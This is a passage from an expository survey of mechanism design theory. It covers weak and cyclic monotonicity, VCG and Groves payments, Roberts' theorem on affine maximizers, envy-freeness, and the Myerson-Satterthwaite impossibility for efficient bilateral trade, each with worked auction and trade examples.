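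Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that weak monotonicity is sufficient for implementation if the rule doesn't randomize and the set of possible valuations contains all those consistent with some ranking of the outcomes, as in an auction of several different objects. They also prove it for identical units when there are upper limits on what each extra unit is worth, including the case where each unit adds less value than the one before. Saks and Yu (2005) extend the result to every convex set of valuations, provided the number of outcomes is finite. Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, in *Monotonicity and Implementability*, allow rules that choose lotteries over outcomes, as long as only finitely many lotteries occur.

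Ashlagi and colleagues give a short proof of sufficiency in supplementary material to that paper. For outcomes j and k, let δ(j, k) be the infimum of v(j) − v(k) over all types v that get j. Suppose there is a valuation v* for which v*(j) − v*(k) is at least δ(j, k) for all j and k. Weak monotonicity implies that δ(j, k) + δ(k, j) is never negative, so v*(j) − v*(k) must equal δ(j, k). We can then charge v*(j) for outcome j. Any type that gets j values it above k by at least δ(j, k), which is the difference in price, so it gains nothing by switching to k.

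In the auction of the lamp and the desk, such a valuation for Ana would be 2 for the desk, 6 for the lamp and 9 for both. Given Ben's report, all four ways of allocating the items would then be worth 9 in total. Charging Ana these amounts makes the efficient rule truthful for her.

If no such valuation exists, the proof cuts the convex set in two with a flat boundary and keeps cutting until each piece either has such a valuation or uses only one outcome. The proof then joins the pieces. The agent's utilities on two neighboring pieces can differ only by a constant along their shared boundary, so adding a constant to one makes them match. A straight line between a valuation in one piece and one in the other crosses this boundary. Along the line, weak monotonicity works as it does for a single value, and neither agent type wants to imitate the other.

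This last step requires the whole line to lie in the set, and it fails when the set has a hole. Suppose the agent's valuation can lie anywhere on the sides of the triangle formed by the three types, but not inside it. The rule chooses B between types 1 and 2, C between types 2 and 3, and A between types 3 and 1. Every pair of valuations satisfies weak monotonicity, but no payments make truthful reporting optimal. As the valuation moves from type 1 to type 2, the agent gets B, and its value for B falls from 1 to 0, so such payments would have to lower its utility by 1. The same happens on the other two sides. After a full trip around the triangle, the agent would be back at the same valuation with a utility 3 lower, which is impossible.

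Ashlagi and colleagues prove that if rules may use lotteries, every set of valuations that has at least two dimensions and isn't convex even after adding its boundary points has a weakly monotone rule that is not implementable. Two valuations count as the same here if they differ by a constant, because only differences between values matter. The result covers sets with holes or dents, including the surface of a sphere, where any loop can be shrunk to a point without leaving the set. Some rules may still be implementable on such a set, and for rules without lotteries weak monotonicity can suffice even there.

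One such case is when items are gross substitutes for bidders, which roughly means that raising the price of one item doesn't reduce their demand for the others. These valuations don't form a convex set, so a weakly monotone rule that uses lotteries is not always implementable. But Rochet's survey reports that Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021) found weak monotonicity to be enough under gross substitutes for rules that choose bundles without lotteries.

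The requirement of finitely many outcomes is also essential. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues' supplement, a buyer who can get up to two identical units values the first at v₁ and the second at v₂, both between 0 and 1. The buyer gets at least one unit with probability (v₁ + 2v₂)/3 and both units with probability v₂/3. If the values change by d₁ and d₂, the weak monotonicity condition becomes (d₁ + d₂)²/3 ≥ 0, which always holds.

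The buyer's utility must rise by two different amounts between the valuations (0, 0) and (1, 1), depending on the path. If v₁ rises first and then v₂, the areas under the two probability curves are 1/6 each, so utility must rise by 1/3. If both values rise together, the area is 2/3, so utility must rise by 2/3. No payments can satisfy both requirements. The set of valuations is a square, which is convex, but no single pair of valuations reveals the inconsistency because the rule uses infinitely many different lotteries.

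### Later extensions

In Saks and Yu's theorem, an agent's type is its list of values for the outcomes. A type may instead be a characteristic such as where a person lives, and the values may depend on it in a complicated way. Kartik and Kleiner (2026), in *Convex Choice*, show that weak monotonicity still suffices for rules with finitely many outcomes if two conditions hold. First, the types must form a convex set, and values must change continuously with type. Second, along any straight line of types, the difference in value between any two outcomes must not switch between rising and falling.

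Suppose a town must choose between two sites for a library, and residents' losses grow with the square of their distance from it. The difference between the losses from the two sites then changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so the condition holds. The condition fails if losses are instead proportional to distance. For example, if one site is at the center of town and the other is a mile east, a resident who lives at the center prefers the central site by a full mile. Residents on the north-south road through the center prefer it by less the farther they live from the center in either direction.

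Other extensions remove the limit on the number of outcomes. Krishnamoorthy and Kushnir (2022), in *A Simple Characterization of Supply Correspondences*, study how a firm's production plan responds to prices. The "law of supply" is weak monotonicity with prices in place of values: if prices p lead to plan z and prices p′ lead to z′, then (p − p′)·(z − z′) ≥ 0. They also assume that the plan doesn't change when all prices rise or fall in proportion, so we can replace p′ by λp′ for any λ > 0 without changing z′. As λ approaches zero, the inequality becomes p·z ≥ p·z′. The firm therefore earns at least as much from its own plan as from any plan it would choose at other prices, so its behavior is consistent with maximizing profit, however many plans there are.

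*Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) studies agents whose private information also affects other agents' values. It finds that weak and cyclic monotonicity still coincide if each agent has a single piece of information that affects that agent's own values for every outcome in the same way, apart from scale. Truthfulness in this setting means only that no agent regrets reporting honestly when the others have also been honest.

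### The VCG mechanism

For the efficient rule, the proof of weak monotonicity already gives suitable payments, so there is no need to search for shortest paths. In that proof, W(a) − W(b), the change in the other agents' total value, took the place of a difference in price. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) traces the resulting VCG mechanism to Vickrey in 1961, Clarke in 1971 and Groves in 1973.

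In the VCG mechanism, all agents report their values, and the mechanism chooses the allocation a* with the largest total reported value. Let M be the largest total reported value that the other agents could have if agent i were absent, and let W(a*) be their total reported value for a*. Agent i pays M − W(a*), the loss that its presence causes the others. With one item, the winner pays the second-highest report.

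To see that the mechanism is truthful, suppose that agent i's report leads to some allocation a. Its utility is

vᵢ(a) − [M − W(a)] = vᵢ(a) + W(a) − M.

Agent i can't affect M, which depends only on the others' reports, so it wants the allocation with the largest vᵢ(a) + W(a). If it reports its true values, the mechanism maximizes this sum. The agent therefore can't do better by reporting anything else, whether or not the others report truthfully.

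The proof also works if M is replaced by any other amount that doesn't depend on agent i's report, and mechanisms that set payments this way are called Groves mechanisms. Brown University's *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025) explains why M is a good choice. When no values are negative, the best total with agent i present is at least M, so a truthful agent never loses by taking part. The others' total with agent i present is at most M, so the mechanism never pays anyone.

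Suppose Ana's new report in the auction of the lamp and the desk gives her true values. She gets the desk and Ben gets the lamp. Without Ana, Ben would get both items, worth 9 to him. He gets only the lamp, worth 7, so Ana pays the difference of 2. Without Ben, Ana would get both items, worth 17 to her. She gets only the desk, worth 12, so Ben pays 5. Net of these payments, Ana gains 10 and Ben gains 2.

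We can also compute what Ana would have to pay for each bundle, given Ben's report:

| Bundle | Ben's loss, which Ana pays | Ana's gain, old valuation | Ana's gain, new valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Desk | 9 − 7 = 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Lamp | 9 − 3 = 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 9 − 0 = 9 | 7 | 8 |

The mechanism in effect offers Ana a price list that her report can't change, and picks the bundle that is best for her according to that report. With the old valuation that is both items, and with the new one it is the desk alone.

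The allocation satisfies weak monotonicity, but the seller's revenue can fall when another bidder joins. Suppose that Cleo would pay 10 for the pair but nothing for either item alone, and that Ben wants only the lamp, which he values at 8. Cleo wins and pays 8. Now Ana joins, and this time she wants only the desk, which she also values at 8. Ana and Ben win, with a total value of 16. Without Ben, the best total for the others would be Cleo's 10, but with him they get Ana's 8, so he pays the difference of 2. Ana also pays 2 by the same reasoning, so the seller's revenue falls from 8 to 4.

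If Ana and Ben each reported 10 instead of 8, they would both pay nothing. Neither could gain from this lie alone, but together they gain 2 each. A single bidder who can register under two names can do the same. Suppose Ana wants both items and values the pair at 9. If she bids honestly, she loses to Cleo, who values the pair at 10. If she instead bids 10 for the lamp under one name and 10 for the desk under another, she gets both for free, and the items no longer go to the bidder who values them most.

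Some of this oddity comes from selling several goods at once. Rochet's survey cites Hart and Reny (2015) on sellers who use the mechanism that earns them the most. With one good, the seller's maximum revenue can't fall when the buyer's values rise, but with several goods it can.

The designer has little freedom to choose other payments when the possible valuations form a connected set. Payments are then fixed up to an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own report, so every truthful and efficient mechanism is a Groves mechanism. When each agent has only a few possible valuations, and the designer knows which ones, the designer has room to choose better payments, as the wide range of payments showed in the example where Ana had three possible valuations. *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) presents an algorithm for a designer who has to pay the agents, such as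 a supervisor who compensates workers and wants the work done with the least total effort. The algorithm uses shortest paths to find the cheapest payments that keep the allocation efficient, the workers truthful and their participation voluntary. These payments generally lie outside the VCG family.

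## Does monotonicity single out the efficient rules?

The efficient rule is weakly monotone, but so are a reserve price and a fixed priority list. How many other rules are weakly monotone depends on which valuations the agents might have. If any valuation is possible, all weakly monotone rules are similar to the efficient rule.

### Roberts' theorem

Kevin Roberts, an economist, proved this in 1979. His theorem assumes a finite list of at least three outcomes. Each agent may have any value for each outcome, positive or negative, and every outcome wins under some set of reports. Any implementable rule then chooses the outcome a with the largest

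k₁v₁(a) + k₂v₂(a) + … + kₙvₙ(a) + C(a).

Here kᵢ is a fixed weight for agent i, and C(a) is a fixed constant for outcome a. No weight is negative and at least one is positive. Economists call such rules affine maximizers. The efficient rule is the one with equal weights and equal constants.

*Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2018) compares this with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which covers choices without payments. In that setting, with at least three outcomes and no limits on preferences, truth-telling is best for everyone only under a dictatorship, where one agent always gets its favorite outcome. A dictatorship is an affine maximizer that puts all the weight on one agent, and payments let the designer spread the weight across agents.

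The theorem fails when there are only two outcomes. Suppose three people take a majority vote between two outcomes. Nobody gains by voting against their own preference, so the rule is implementable without payments. But the result doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, so no set of weights and constants reproduces the rule.

According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Roberts' theorem is central to the computer science literature on mechanism design, but the classical literature rarely mentions it.

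### From monotonicity to a weighted sum

Roberts' proof uses a condition called positive association of differences. Suppose a rule chooses outcome a, and the reports then change so that every agent's value for a rises by more than its value for any other outcome. The condition requires that the rule still choose a.

Every weakly monotone rule satisfies this. We can change the agents' reports one at a time. Under weak monotonicity, the first change can move the outcome from a to b only if that agent's value for b rises by at least as much as its value for a. Its value for b rises by less, so the outcome stays at a. The same holds for each later change.

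Dobzinski and Nisan call the original proof somewhat "magical" in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, and several simpler proofs now exist. Mishra and Sen start with rules that treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping everyone's values for two outcomes also swaps those outcomes' chances of being chosen. With two agents, we can then describe each outcome by a pair of numbers, such as (8, 1) if Ana values it at 8 and Ben at 1.

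The first step is to show that the rule ranks these pairs consistently. If it ranks (8, 1) above (4, 8) when a third outcome is worth (2, 5), positive association of differences implies that it does so whatever the third outcome is worth. The ranking is also transitive, so if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. Mishra and Sen prove this with a case in which x, y and z are all available, which is why the proof needs three outcomes.

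The ranking has three more properties. A pair that is higher for both agents ranks higher. Adding the same amounts to each of two pairs, say 3 for Ana and 5 for Ben, doesn't change which ranks higher. The ranking has no sudden jumps.

A ranking with these properties must follow a weighted sum. Suppose x and y both rank at least as high as z, but their midpoint m ranks below z. Then x and y both rank above m. Adding m − x to x gives m, and adding it to m gives y. Since x ranks above m, m must rank above y, which contradicts y ranking above m. So the pairs that rank at least as high as z form a convex set, and a similar argument shows that the pairs that rank below z do too. A straight line separates the two sets. The lines for different choices of z are parallel, because adding the same amounts to every pair doesn't change the ranking. Their common slope gives the ratio of the two weights.

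If the rule doesn't treat outcomes alike, Mishra and Sen first find a number κ(a) for each outcome a such that all the outcomes tie when everyone values each a at κ(a). Subtracting κ(a) from everyone's value for a gives a rule that does treat outcomes alike. The constants, which measure the head start the original rule gives each outcome, are C(a) = −κ(a) once the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The subtraction shifts everyone's values, so it needs a domain with no limits on them.

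### The cost of unequal weights

Suppose Ana and Ben must choose one project for a shared plot of land, and the rule gives Ana a weight of 2 and Ben a weight of 1.

| Project | Ana's value | Ben's value | Total value | 2 × Ana + Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 8 | 1 | 9 | 17 |
| Workshop | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Pond | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The rule chooses the garden, although the workshop is worth 3 more in total. To make the rule truthful, the designer can charge each agent the weighted loss it causes the others, divided by its own weight. Without Ana, Ben would get the workshop, worth 8 to him, instead of the garden, worth 1. Ana therefore pays for his loss of 7 divided by her weight, or 7/2 = 3.50. Ben pays nothing because the garden is also Ana's favorite.

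Ana gains 4.50. If she had misreported to get the workshop, she would have paid nothing and gained 4. Ben gains 1. He could have gotten the workshop by exaggerating its value, but he would have paid 2 × (8 − 4) = 8, which is exactly what it is worth to him. In the VCG mechanism, Ana would have paid 7 for the garden, so her weight of 2 in effect gives her a 50% discount.

If values can't be negative, this rule always achieves at least half of the largest possible total, because the weighted sum lies between the total and twice the total. The loss has no limit if values can be negative. Suppose a factory is worth 10 to Ana and −19 to Ben, while doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The weighted sum is 1, so the rule chooses the factory, and the total is −9 instead of 0. Multiplying both values by 1,000 would raise the loss to 9,000.

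Unequal constants have a more limited effect. With equal weights and a constant of 6 for the pond, the pond scores 13 and beats the workshop, at a loss of 5 in value. When every weight is 1, the loss never exceeds the gap between the largest and smallest constants. A constant can also make the rule count a cost, such as a constant of −3 for a garden that costs the town 3 to build. A reserve price of 15 in an auction works like a constant of 15 for keeping the item, which is efficient if the item is worth 15 to the seller.

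### Treating outcomes and agents alike

Two symmetry requirements rule out everything but the efficient rule. The first is neutrality, which means that the names of the outcomes don't matter. If everyone values all the outcomes equally, swapping two of them changes nothing, so a neutral rule must treat them as tied. An affine maximizer does so only if the two outcomes have equal constants.

The second requirement is anonymity, meaning that the choice doesn't depend on the agents' names. Suppose that Ana values the garden at 1 and the workshop at 0, that Ben values them the other way around, and that both strongly dislike the pond. With a weight of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, the rule chooses the garden. If Ana and Ben exchange valuations, it chooses the workshop, so it isn't anonymous. The rule is anonymous only if the weights are equal.

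With no limits on valuations, the efficient rule is the only implementable rule that is both neutral and anonymous. Mishra and Sen extend this result to some bounded domains, such as the one where each agent's value for each outcome can be any number from 0 to a common limit.

Whether neutrality is reasonable depends on the setting. Mishra and Sen give the example of a city planner who must choose an opera house, a school or a park and has no preference among them. If the three cost the city different amounts, the planner should take this into account, so the right rule has unequal constants.

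### Other rules on restricted domains

With limits on valuations, some implementable rules are not affine maximizers. Mishra and Sen describe an example by Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu in which two agents have values between 0 and 1 for outcomes A, B and C. The rule amounts to this:

- If Ana values C at least 0.5 more than B, choose C.
- Otherwise, subtract 1.5 from the total value of A and choose the outcome with the largest total.

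Suppose Ana values B at 0.2 and C at 0.8, while Ben values B at 0.9 and C at 0.1. The rule chooses C, worth 0.9 in total, although B is worth 1.1.

Ben can't gain by lying. His report either has no effect or enters an ordinary comparison of totals, for which Groves payments work. Ana can get C instead of B by paying an amount equal to Ben's loss, capped at 0.5. The cap matters only when Ben values B at least 0.5 more than C. In that case B's total is above 0.5, while A's total can't reach 0.5 after the deduction, so A can't be chosen and the cap doesn't distort a choice that involves A. If values had no upper limit, A could still be chosen, and by Roberts' theorem no such exception would be possible.

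Auctions restrict valuations even more. Bidders usually care only about what they receive, so Ana has the same value for every outcome in which she gets nothing. With one item, the seller could compare Ana's report with the square of Ben's and give the item to whoever has the larger number, so Ben would win with a report of 4 against Ana's 10. This rule is monotone and therefore implementable, but no weighted sum produces it.

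Dobzinski and Nisan (2010), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, were surprised to find that such rules exist even when bidders want several items and the auction must come close to efficiency. Their "triage" auctions sell identical items to two bidders. For any ε > 0, some of these auctions are not affine maximizers but always come within a factor of 1 + ε of the largest total value.

One version of the triage auction for two items guarantees at least 80% of the largest possible total value. In an example with two bidders, Alice values one item at 9 and two at 10, while Bob values one at 2 and two at 4. The VCG mechanism would offer Bob one item for 1, which is Alice's loss from giving up her second item. The triage auction raises a bidder's prices above the VCG prices when the other bidder's value for one item is at least 80% of their value for both. Alice's ratio is 90%, so Bob's price for both items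 rises from 10 to 9/0.8 = 11.25, and his price for one rises by the same amount, from 1 to 2.25. Bob buys nothing, Alice buys one item for 2, and the other item stays unsold. The total value is 9, but giving each bidder one item would have produced 11.

Dobzinski and Nisan also prove that these are the only truthful auctions of two items to two bidders that always achieve more than half of the largest total, provided that prices scale with the bids, as they would if everyone switched from dollars to cents. So requiring approximate efficiency can partly replace the assumption of an unrestricted domain in Roberts' theorem. For most domains between a single value and unrestricted valuations, nobody has found a general formula for the implementable rules.

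### Payments for the efficient rule

A designer who has settled on the efficient rule must still choose the payments. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that only Groves payments make the efficient rule truthful when valuations are unrestricted. Bengt Holmström extended the result to connected domains in 1979.

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and fix the others' reports. As before, W(a) is the others' total value for outcome a, and p(a) is the payment that agent i makes when a is chosen. Take two outcomes, a and b, and a valuation on the border between the reports that lead to a and those that lead to b. At this border the efficient rule is indifferent, so

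vᵢ(a) + W(a) = vᵢ(b) + W(b).

The agent must be indifferent there too, because otherwise a type close to the border would lie to cross it. So

vᵢ(a) − p(a) = vᵢ(b) − p(b).

Subtracting gives p(a) + W(a) = p(b) + W(b). If the domain is connected, a chain of such borders links all the outcomes the agent can bring about, so p + W has the same value M for all of them. Then p(a) = M − W(a), which is a Groves payment.

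The relevant domain is the set of valuations agent i might have given the others' reports. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives an example in which the auctioneer doesn't know whether an item is good or bad, but knows that the bids will all be close to either a high number or a low one. The set of possible combinations of bids has a gap, but anyone who knows the other bids knows which group the last bid belongs to. Within that group there is no gap, so only Groves payments work.

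If there is a gap, the seller may be able to charge more. In another example from Prasad and colleagues, there are two items, A and B. Bidder 1 wants exactly one of them and values it at 4 or more, but the seller doesn't know which. Bidder 2 values B at 3, and bidder 3 values A at 1. Suppose bidder 1 wants A and values it at 5. The VCG mechanism charges 1, the value that bidder 3 loses. The highest Groves payment that never makes bidder 1 regret taking part is 2. But the seller could charge bidder 1 a price of 4 for either item. Bidder 1 would always get the item it wants for 4, so it would have no reason to lie. This isn't a Groves payment, because the sum p + W is 4 + 3 = 7 for item A and 4 + 1 = 5 for item B. They show that every truthful and efficient mechanism has payments of the form M(a) − W(a), where M(a) can depend on the outcome, and they derive the highest possible payments.

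### Envy-free prices

Efficiency is also connected to fairness. An outcome is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's bundle and payment to their own. Haake, Raith and Su showed that envy-free payments exist exactly when the allocation is locally efficient, meaning that no swapping of whole bundles among the agents would raise the total value. *On the Interplay between Incentive Compatibility and Envy Freeness* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) builds on this theorem.

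Local efficiency is weaker than efficiency. Under Ana's old report in the auction of the lamp and the desk, giving her the desk and Ben the lamp yields a total of 15, which is 1 less than the largest possible total. Swapping the two items would lower the total to 13, so this allocation is locally efficient but not efficient. If the lamp costs between 2 and 4 more than the desk, neither envies the other.

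The proof works like that of Rochet's theorem, with the agents themselves in place of one agent's possible reports.

Neither truthfulness nor envy-freeness implies the other. The fixed priority list that always gives Cleo the item is truthful, but no payments can remove the envy, because Ana values the item more. Cohen and colleagues divide a good between two agents so that the one who values it more gets the larger share, but the smaller share shrinks as its owner's value rises. If the agents value the whole good at 1 and 3, the first gets 1/8, and if the first agent's value rises to 2, that agent's share falls to 1/20. Some payments make this rule envy-free because it is locally efficient, but none make it truthful because it is not monotone.

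Even the efficient rule with Groves payments can cause envy. Suppose Ana gets the item and pays 4, while Ben receives 6 and Cleo receives 3. These are Groves payments, but Cleo would rather have Ben's 6. The VCG mechanism, in which Ana pays 7 and the others pay nothing, is truthful and envy-free.

In *Endogenous shareholding auctions*, Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026) ask which other mechanisms are truthful, efficient and envy-free, and never leave anyone worse off for taking part. In their model, a producer sells identical units to buyers who want one each. Everyone knows the production costs, and each unit costs at least as much to produce as the one before. If the units already exist, only the VCG mechanism qualifies. If the seller produces them after the auction, other mechanisms that share the profit with the buyers can also qualify.

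In one of their examples, four units would cost 1, 9, 17 and 29 to make, and four buyers have values of 30, 27, 22 and 5. Making three units is efficient. The VCG mechanism would charge 17 for each, and the producer would earn 51 − 27 = 24. In the new auction, each winner pays 17 but gets 4 back, and the loser gets 9, which leaves the producer with 3. The refunds give no buyer a reason to lie, because each buyer's price and refund depend only on the other buyers' reports.

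Other ideas of fairness conflict with efficiency. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (Kurashita and Sakai, 2025) studies the requirement that there be one reference bundle, with or without an item, that each agent likes as much as what it gets. If Ana buys the item for 7, she gains 3 while Ben and Cleo gain 0. The reference bundle can't be "no item, no payment", which is worth 0 to Ana. It can't include the item either, because Ben and Cleo value the item differently but both gain 0. Kurashita and Sakai show that truthful mechanisms that never pay agents or make anyone worse off can't be both efficient and fair in this sense unless there are at least as many items as agents minus one. The mechanisms that meet the requirement usually don't hand out any items.

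### Beyond quasilinear utility

The theorems so far assume quasilinear utility. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts' theorem to some preferences that are not quasilinear, if the mechanism also never pays agents and never leaves them worse off for taking part.

Tierney (2022), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Matching with Transfers*, studies auctions of packages of items in which a buyer's willingness to pay may depend on its wealth. The result doesn't assume any efficiency. It requires that a rule be truthful and have three other properties:

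- **Joint monotonicity.** Suppose the preferences of two agents change, but any alternative that either now likes at least as much as its current bundle was already at least as good before. Both must then get something they like at least as much as their old bundle, according to their new preferences.
- **Anonymity in welfare.** If agents exchange preferences, they also exchange how well off they are.
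- **Continuity in welfare.** Small changes in preferences have only small effects on how well off people are.

If the range of possible preferences is rich enough, any such rule is conditionally efficient, meaning that no reassignment of the packages it hands out makes someone better off and nobody worse off without costing the seller money. It is also envy-free. The designer can therefore decide which packages to hand out, but not who gets them. With one item, for example, the designer can still set a reserve price but can't use a fixed priority list.

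Anonymity is essential here, and treating identical agents equally is not enough. Suppose Cleo always gets the item and pays Ana's value for it. If they have the same value, both gain 0, so the rule treats identical agents equally. It is also jointly monotone and continuous, and neither agent can affect what she gets or pays. But the rule is inefficient, because Cleo gets the item even when Ana values it more. Tierney leaves open whether continuity is essential.

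With quasilinear utility, Tierney replaces truthfulness and joint monotonicity with the requirement that no agent can gain by lying alone and no two agents can both gain by lying together. If each buyer wants only one item, two more conditions single out the efficient rule. The mechanism must never pay a buyer to take an item, and never leave an item unassigned if someone would be better off taking it for free. The second condition rules out reserve prices, and the payments must then be Groves payments.

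Tierney shows that when buyers want packages, no mechanism can assign packages efficiently, charge nothing to buyers who get nothing, and prevent pairs of buyers from both gaining by lying together. Any mechanism that did all this would have to be the VCG mechanism, and by the theorem it would be envy-free. But Pápai showed in 2003 that Groves payments can't always prevent envy when buyers want packages.

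## What stands in the way of an efficient allocation?

The VCG mechanism makes the efficient rule truthful only if someone covers any shortfall in the payments, each agent knows what every outcome is worth to it, a computer can find the best allocation, and the agents can pay. Efficiency can fail when any of these conditions is not met. In most of these cases the efficient rule is still monotone, and it stops being monotone only when one agent's information affects another agent's value.

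### Trade between a buyer and a seller

Suppose Ben owns a lamp that Ana might buy. Each knows only their own value for the lamp and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Trade is efficient whenever Ana's value v is above Ben's value c. The rule of trading only in those cases is monotone, because a higher v can only help Ana get the lamp and a higher c can only help Ben keep it.

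When they trade, the VCG mechanism charges Ana c, the value Ben gives up, and pays Ben v, the lamp's value to Ana. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.3, Ana pays 0.3, Ben receives 0.8, and someone else has to supply the missing 0.5. The shortfall always equals the gain from trade, v − c. It averages 1/6 over all possible pairs of values, counting 0 when there is no trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other payments avoid this problem. They required only that honesty be each trader's best choice on average when the other trader is honest, and that neither trader, knowing their own value, expect to lose by taking part. These conditions are weaker than the ones the VCG mechanism satisfies.

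Myerson's payment formula gives a short proof for this example. If Ana's value is t, she gets the lamp with probability t, the chance that Ben's value is lower. If her value is v, her expected gain is at least the area under this probability curve from 0 to v, which is v²/2. Averaged over all her possible values, that is 1/6. By the same reasoning, if Ben's value is c, he expects to gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two traders must therefore receive at least 1/3 between them on average, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider has to provide the other 1/6.

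The result holds whenever the two values vary continuously over ranges that overlap. If F is the seller's distribution and G the buyer's, the smallest subsidy is the integral of F(t)(1 − G(t)) from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest.

Efficient trade can be possible when there are gaps between the possible values. Suppose the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, they trade only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, which is the only case in which trade is efficient.

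### The best feasible trade

With values uniform on 0 to 1, a mechanism can do without a subsidy only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2 on average when they trade. Under the efficient rule the average gap is only 1/3, so the designer has to give up some trades. Giving up those with the smallest gaps sacrifices the least gain from trade. If the two trade only when the gap is at least d, the average gap is d + (1 − d)/3, which reaches 1/2 when d is 1/4.

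The best feasible mechanism therefore trades only when the values differ by at least 1/4. Its expected gain is 9/64, about 84% of the maximum possible 1/6, and trade takes place 28% of the time instead of 50%.

A simple bargaining game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson leads to the same result. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. At equilibrium, a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If Ben's value is 0.4 and Ana's is 0.6, he asks for about 0.52 and she offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. No equilibrium of any other voluntary bargaining game yields a larger average gain from trade.

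A profit-seeking broker would restrict trade further. If the traders can deal only through the broker, the most profitable rule allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The expected gain from trade falls to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of it.

All these rules are monotone, but requiring both voluntary participation and balanced payments rules out full efficiency. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that is efficient, balances the budget and makes honesty each person's best strategy on average, but some people would rather not take part once they know their own values.

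Voluntary participation can reduce efficiency even more for public projects. The Academy cites a result by Mailath and Postlewaite that if everyone must agree to a project, the probability of funding it approaches zero as the number of people grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the group would be better off with the project. The Academy suggests that this may be why French villages, which required unanimity, were slower than English ones to enclose open fields and drain marshland.

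In trade between two parties, a feasible mechanism can always secure at least 1/3.15, or about 32%, of the gains from full efficiency, whatever the distributions of their values. *Non-excludable Bilateral Trade between Groups*, by Xu, Zhang and Conitzer, cites this 2022 result by Fei and also studies trade between two groups, such as a soccer club that wants to buy the use of another club's field. All members of a club share the same outcome and payment. If buyers value the field more than sellers on average, a vote at a fixed price comes close to full efficiency as the clubs grow. The participation requirement is weaker, though, because it applies to each club as a whole rather than to every member.

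The theorem also depends on quasilinear utility. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) instead assume that people want the good more as they get richer. They find that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the traders' utility too strongly.

### Incentive efficiency

If no feasible mechanism is fully efficient, designers need a standard for comparing the feasible ones. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency. They differ in whether we judge people's welfare before anyone knows their own value (ex ante), when each person knows only their own (interim), or when all the values are known (ex post). They also differ in whether they account for people's incentives to lie.

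A mechanism is incentive efficient if no other feasible mechanism would be better for everyone. The Academy defines it as a mechanism that maximizes some weighted sum of the agents' expected payoffs, subject to honesty being best for each of them.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates the idea with a seller whose value is $0 or $80 and a buyer whose value is $100 or $20, with all four combinations equally likely. Trade is efficient unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are the eager types, and the $80 seller and the $20 buyer are the reluctant types.

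Suppose a mediator always recommends a price halfway between the values the buyer and seller report. An honest, eager seller gets $10 from a reluctant buyer and $50 from an eager one, or $30 on average. The seller does better by claiming a value of $80, because an eager buyer then pays $90 and a reluctant one doesn't buy, for an average of $45.

Now let the mediator treat the two sides alike. Two eager traders always trade at $50. If only one of them is eager, they trade with probability q, and the eager one makes a profit of y. An eager trader is honest if

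½qy + 25 ≥ ½q(100 − y),

which simplifies to q ≤ 25/(50 − y). The profit y can't be more than 20, because a reluctant trader would then lose money. The table shows three plans that set q as high as honesty allows.

| Eager trader's profit y | Chance of trade q | Expected gain if eager | Expected gain if reluctant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5/6 | $33.33 | $0 | $16.67 |
| $10 | 5/8 | $28.13 | $3.13 | $15.63 |
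| $0 | 1/2 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |

Traders who don't yet know their own values would choose the plan with y = 20, so that plan is ex ante incentive efficient. Under it, a beneficial trade still fails to happen one time in twelve, the lowest rate any feasible plan can achieve. But a seller who already knows that the object is worth $80 to them would prefer the plan with y = 0. All three plans are interim incentive efficient, because no feasible mechanism is better than any of them for every type of trader.

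In this example, whether the allocation is efficient also depends on who owns the object at the start. Suppose the owner values it at $20 or $100 and the potential buyer values it at $0 or $80. Trade is then efficient only when the owner's value is $20 and the buyer's is $80, and at a fixed price of $50 they trade only in that case. Ronald Coase argued that without transaction costs, free trade leads to an efficient allocation whoever owns the property first. Myerson treats the incentive to misreport as one source of those costs.

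Incentive efficiency doesn't guarantee that people will accept a rule. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone may vote to replace an incentive-efficient rule with another.

### Information that affects other people's values

The efficient rule may not be monotone when one agent's private information affects another agent's value more than its own. Suppose agent 1 has a private signal s about an item, which is worth s + 3 to agent 1 and 2s to agent 2. When s is 2, the values are 5 and 4, so agent 1 should get the item. If s rises to 4, the values become 7 and 8, so agent 1 loses the item to agent 2 under the efficient rule.

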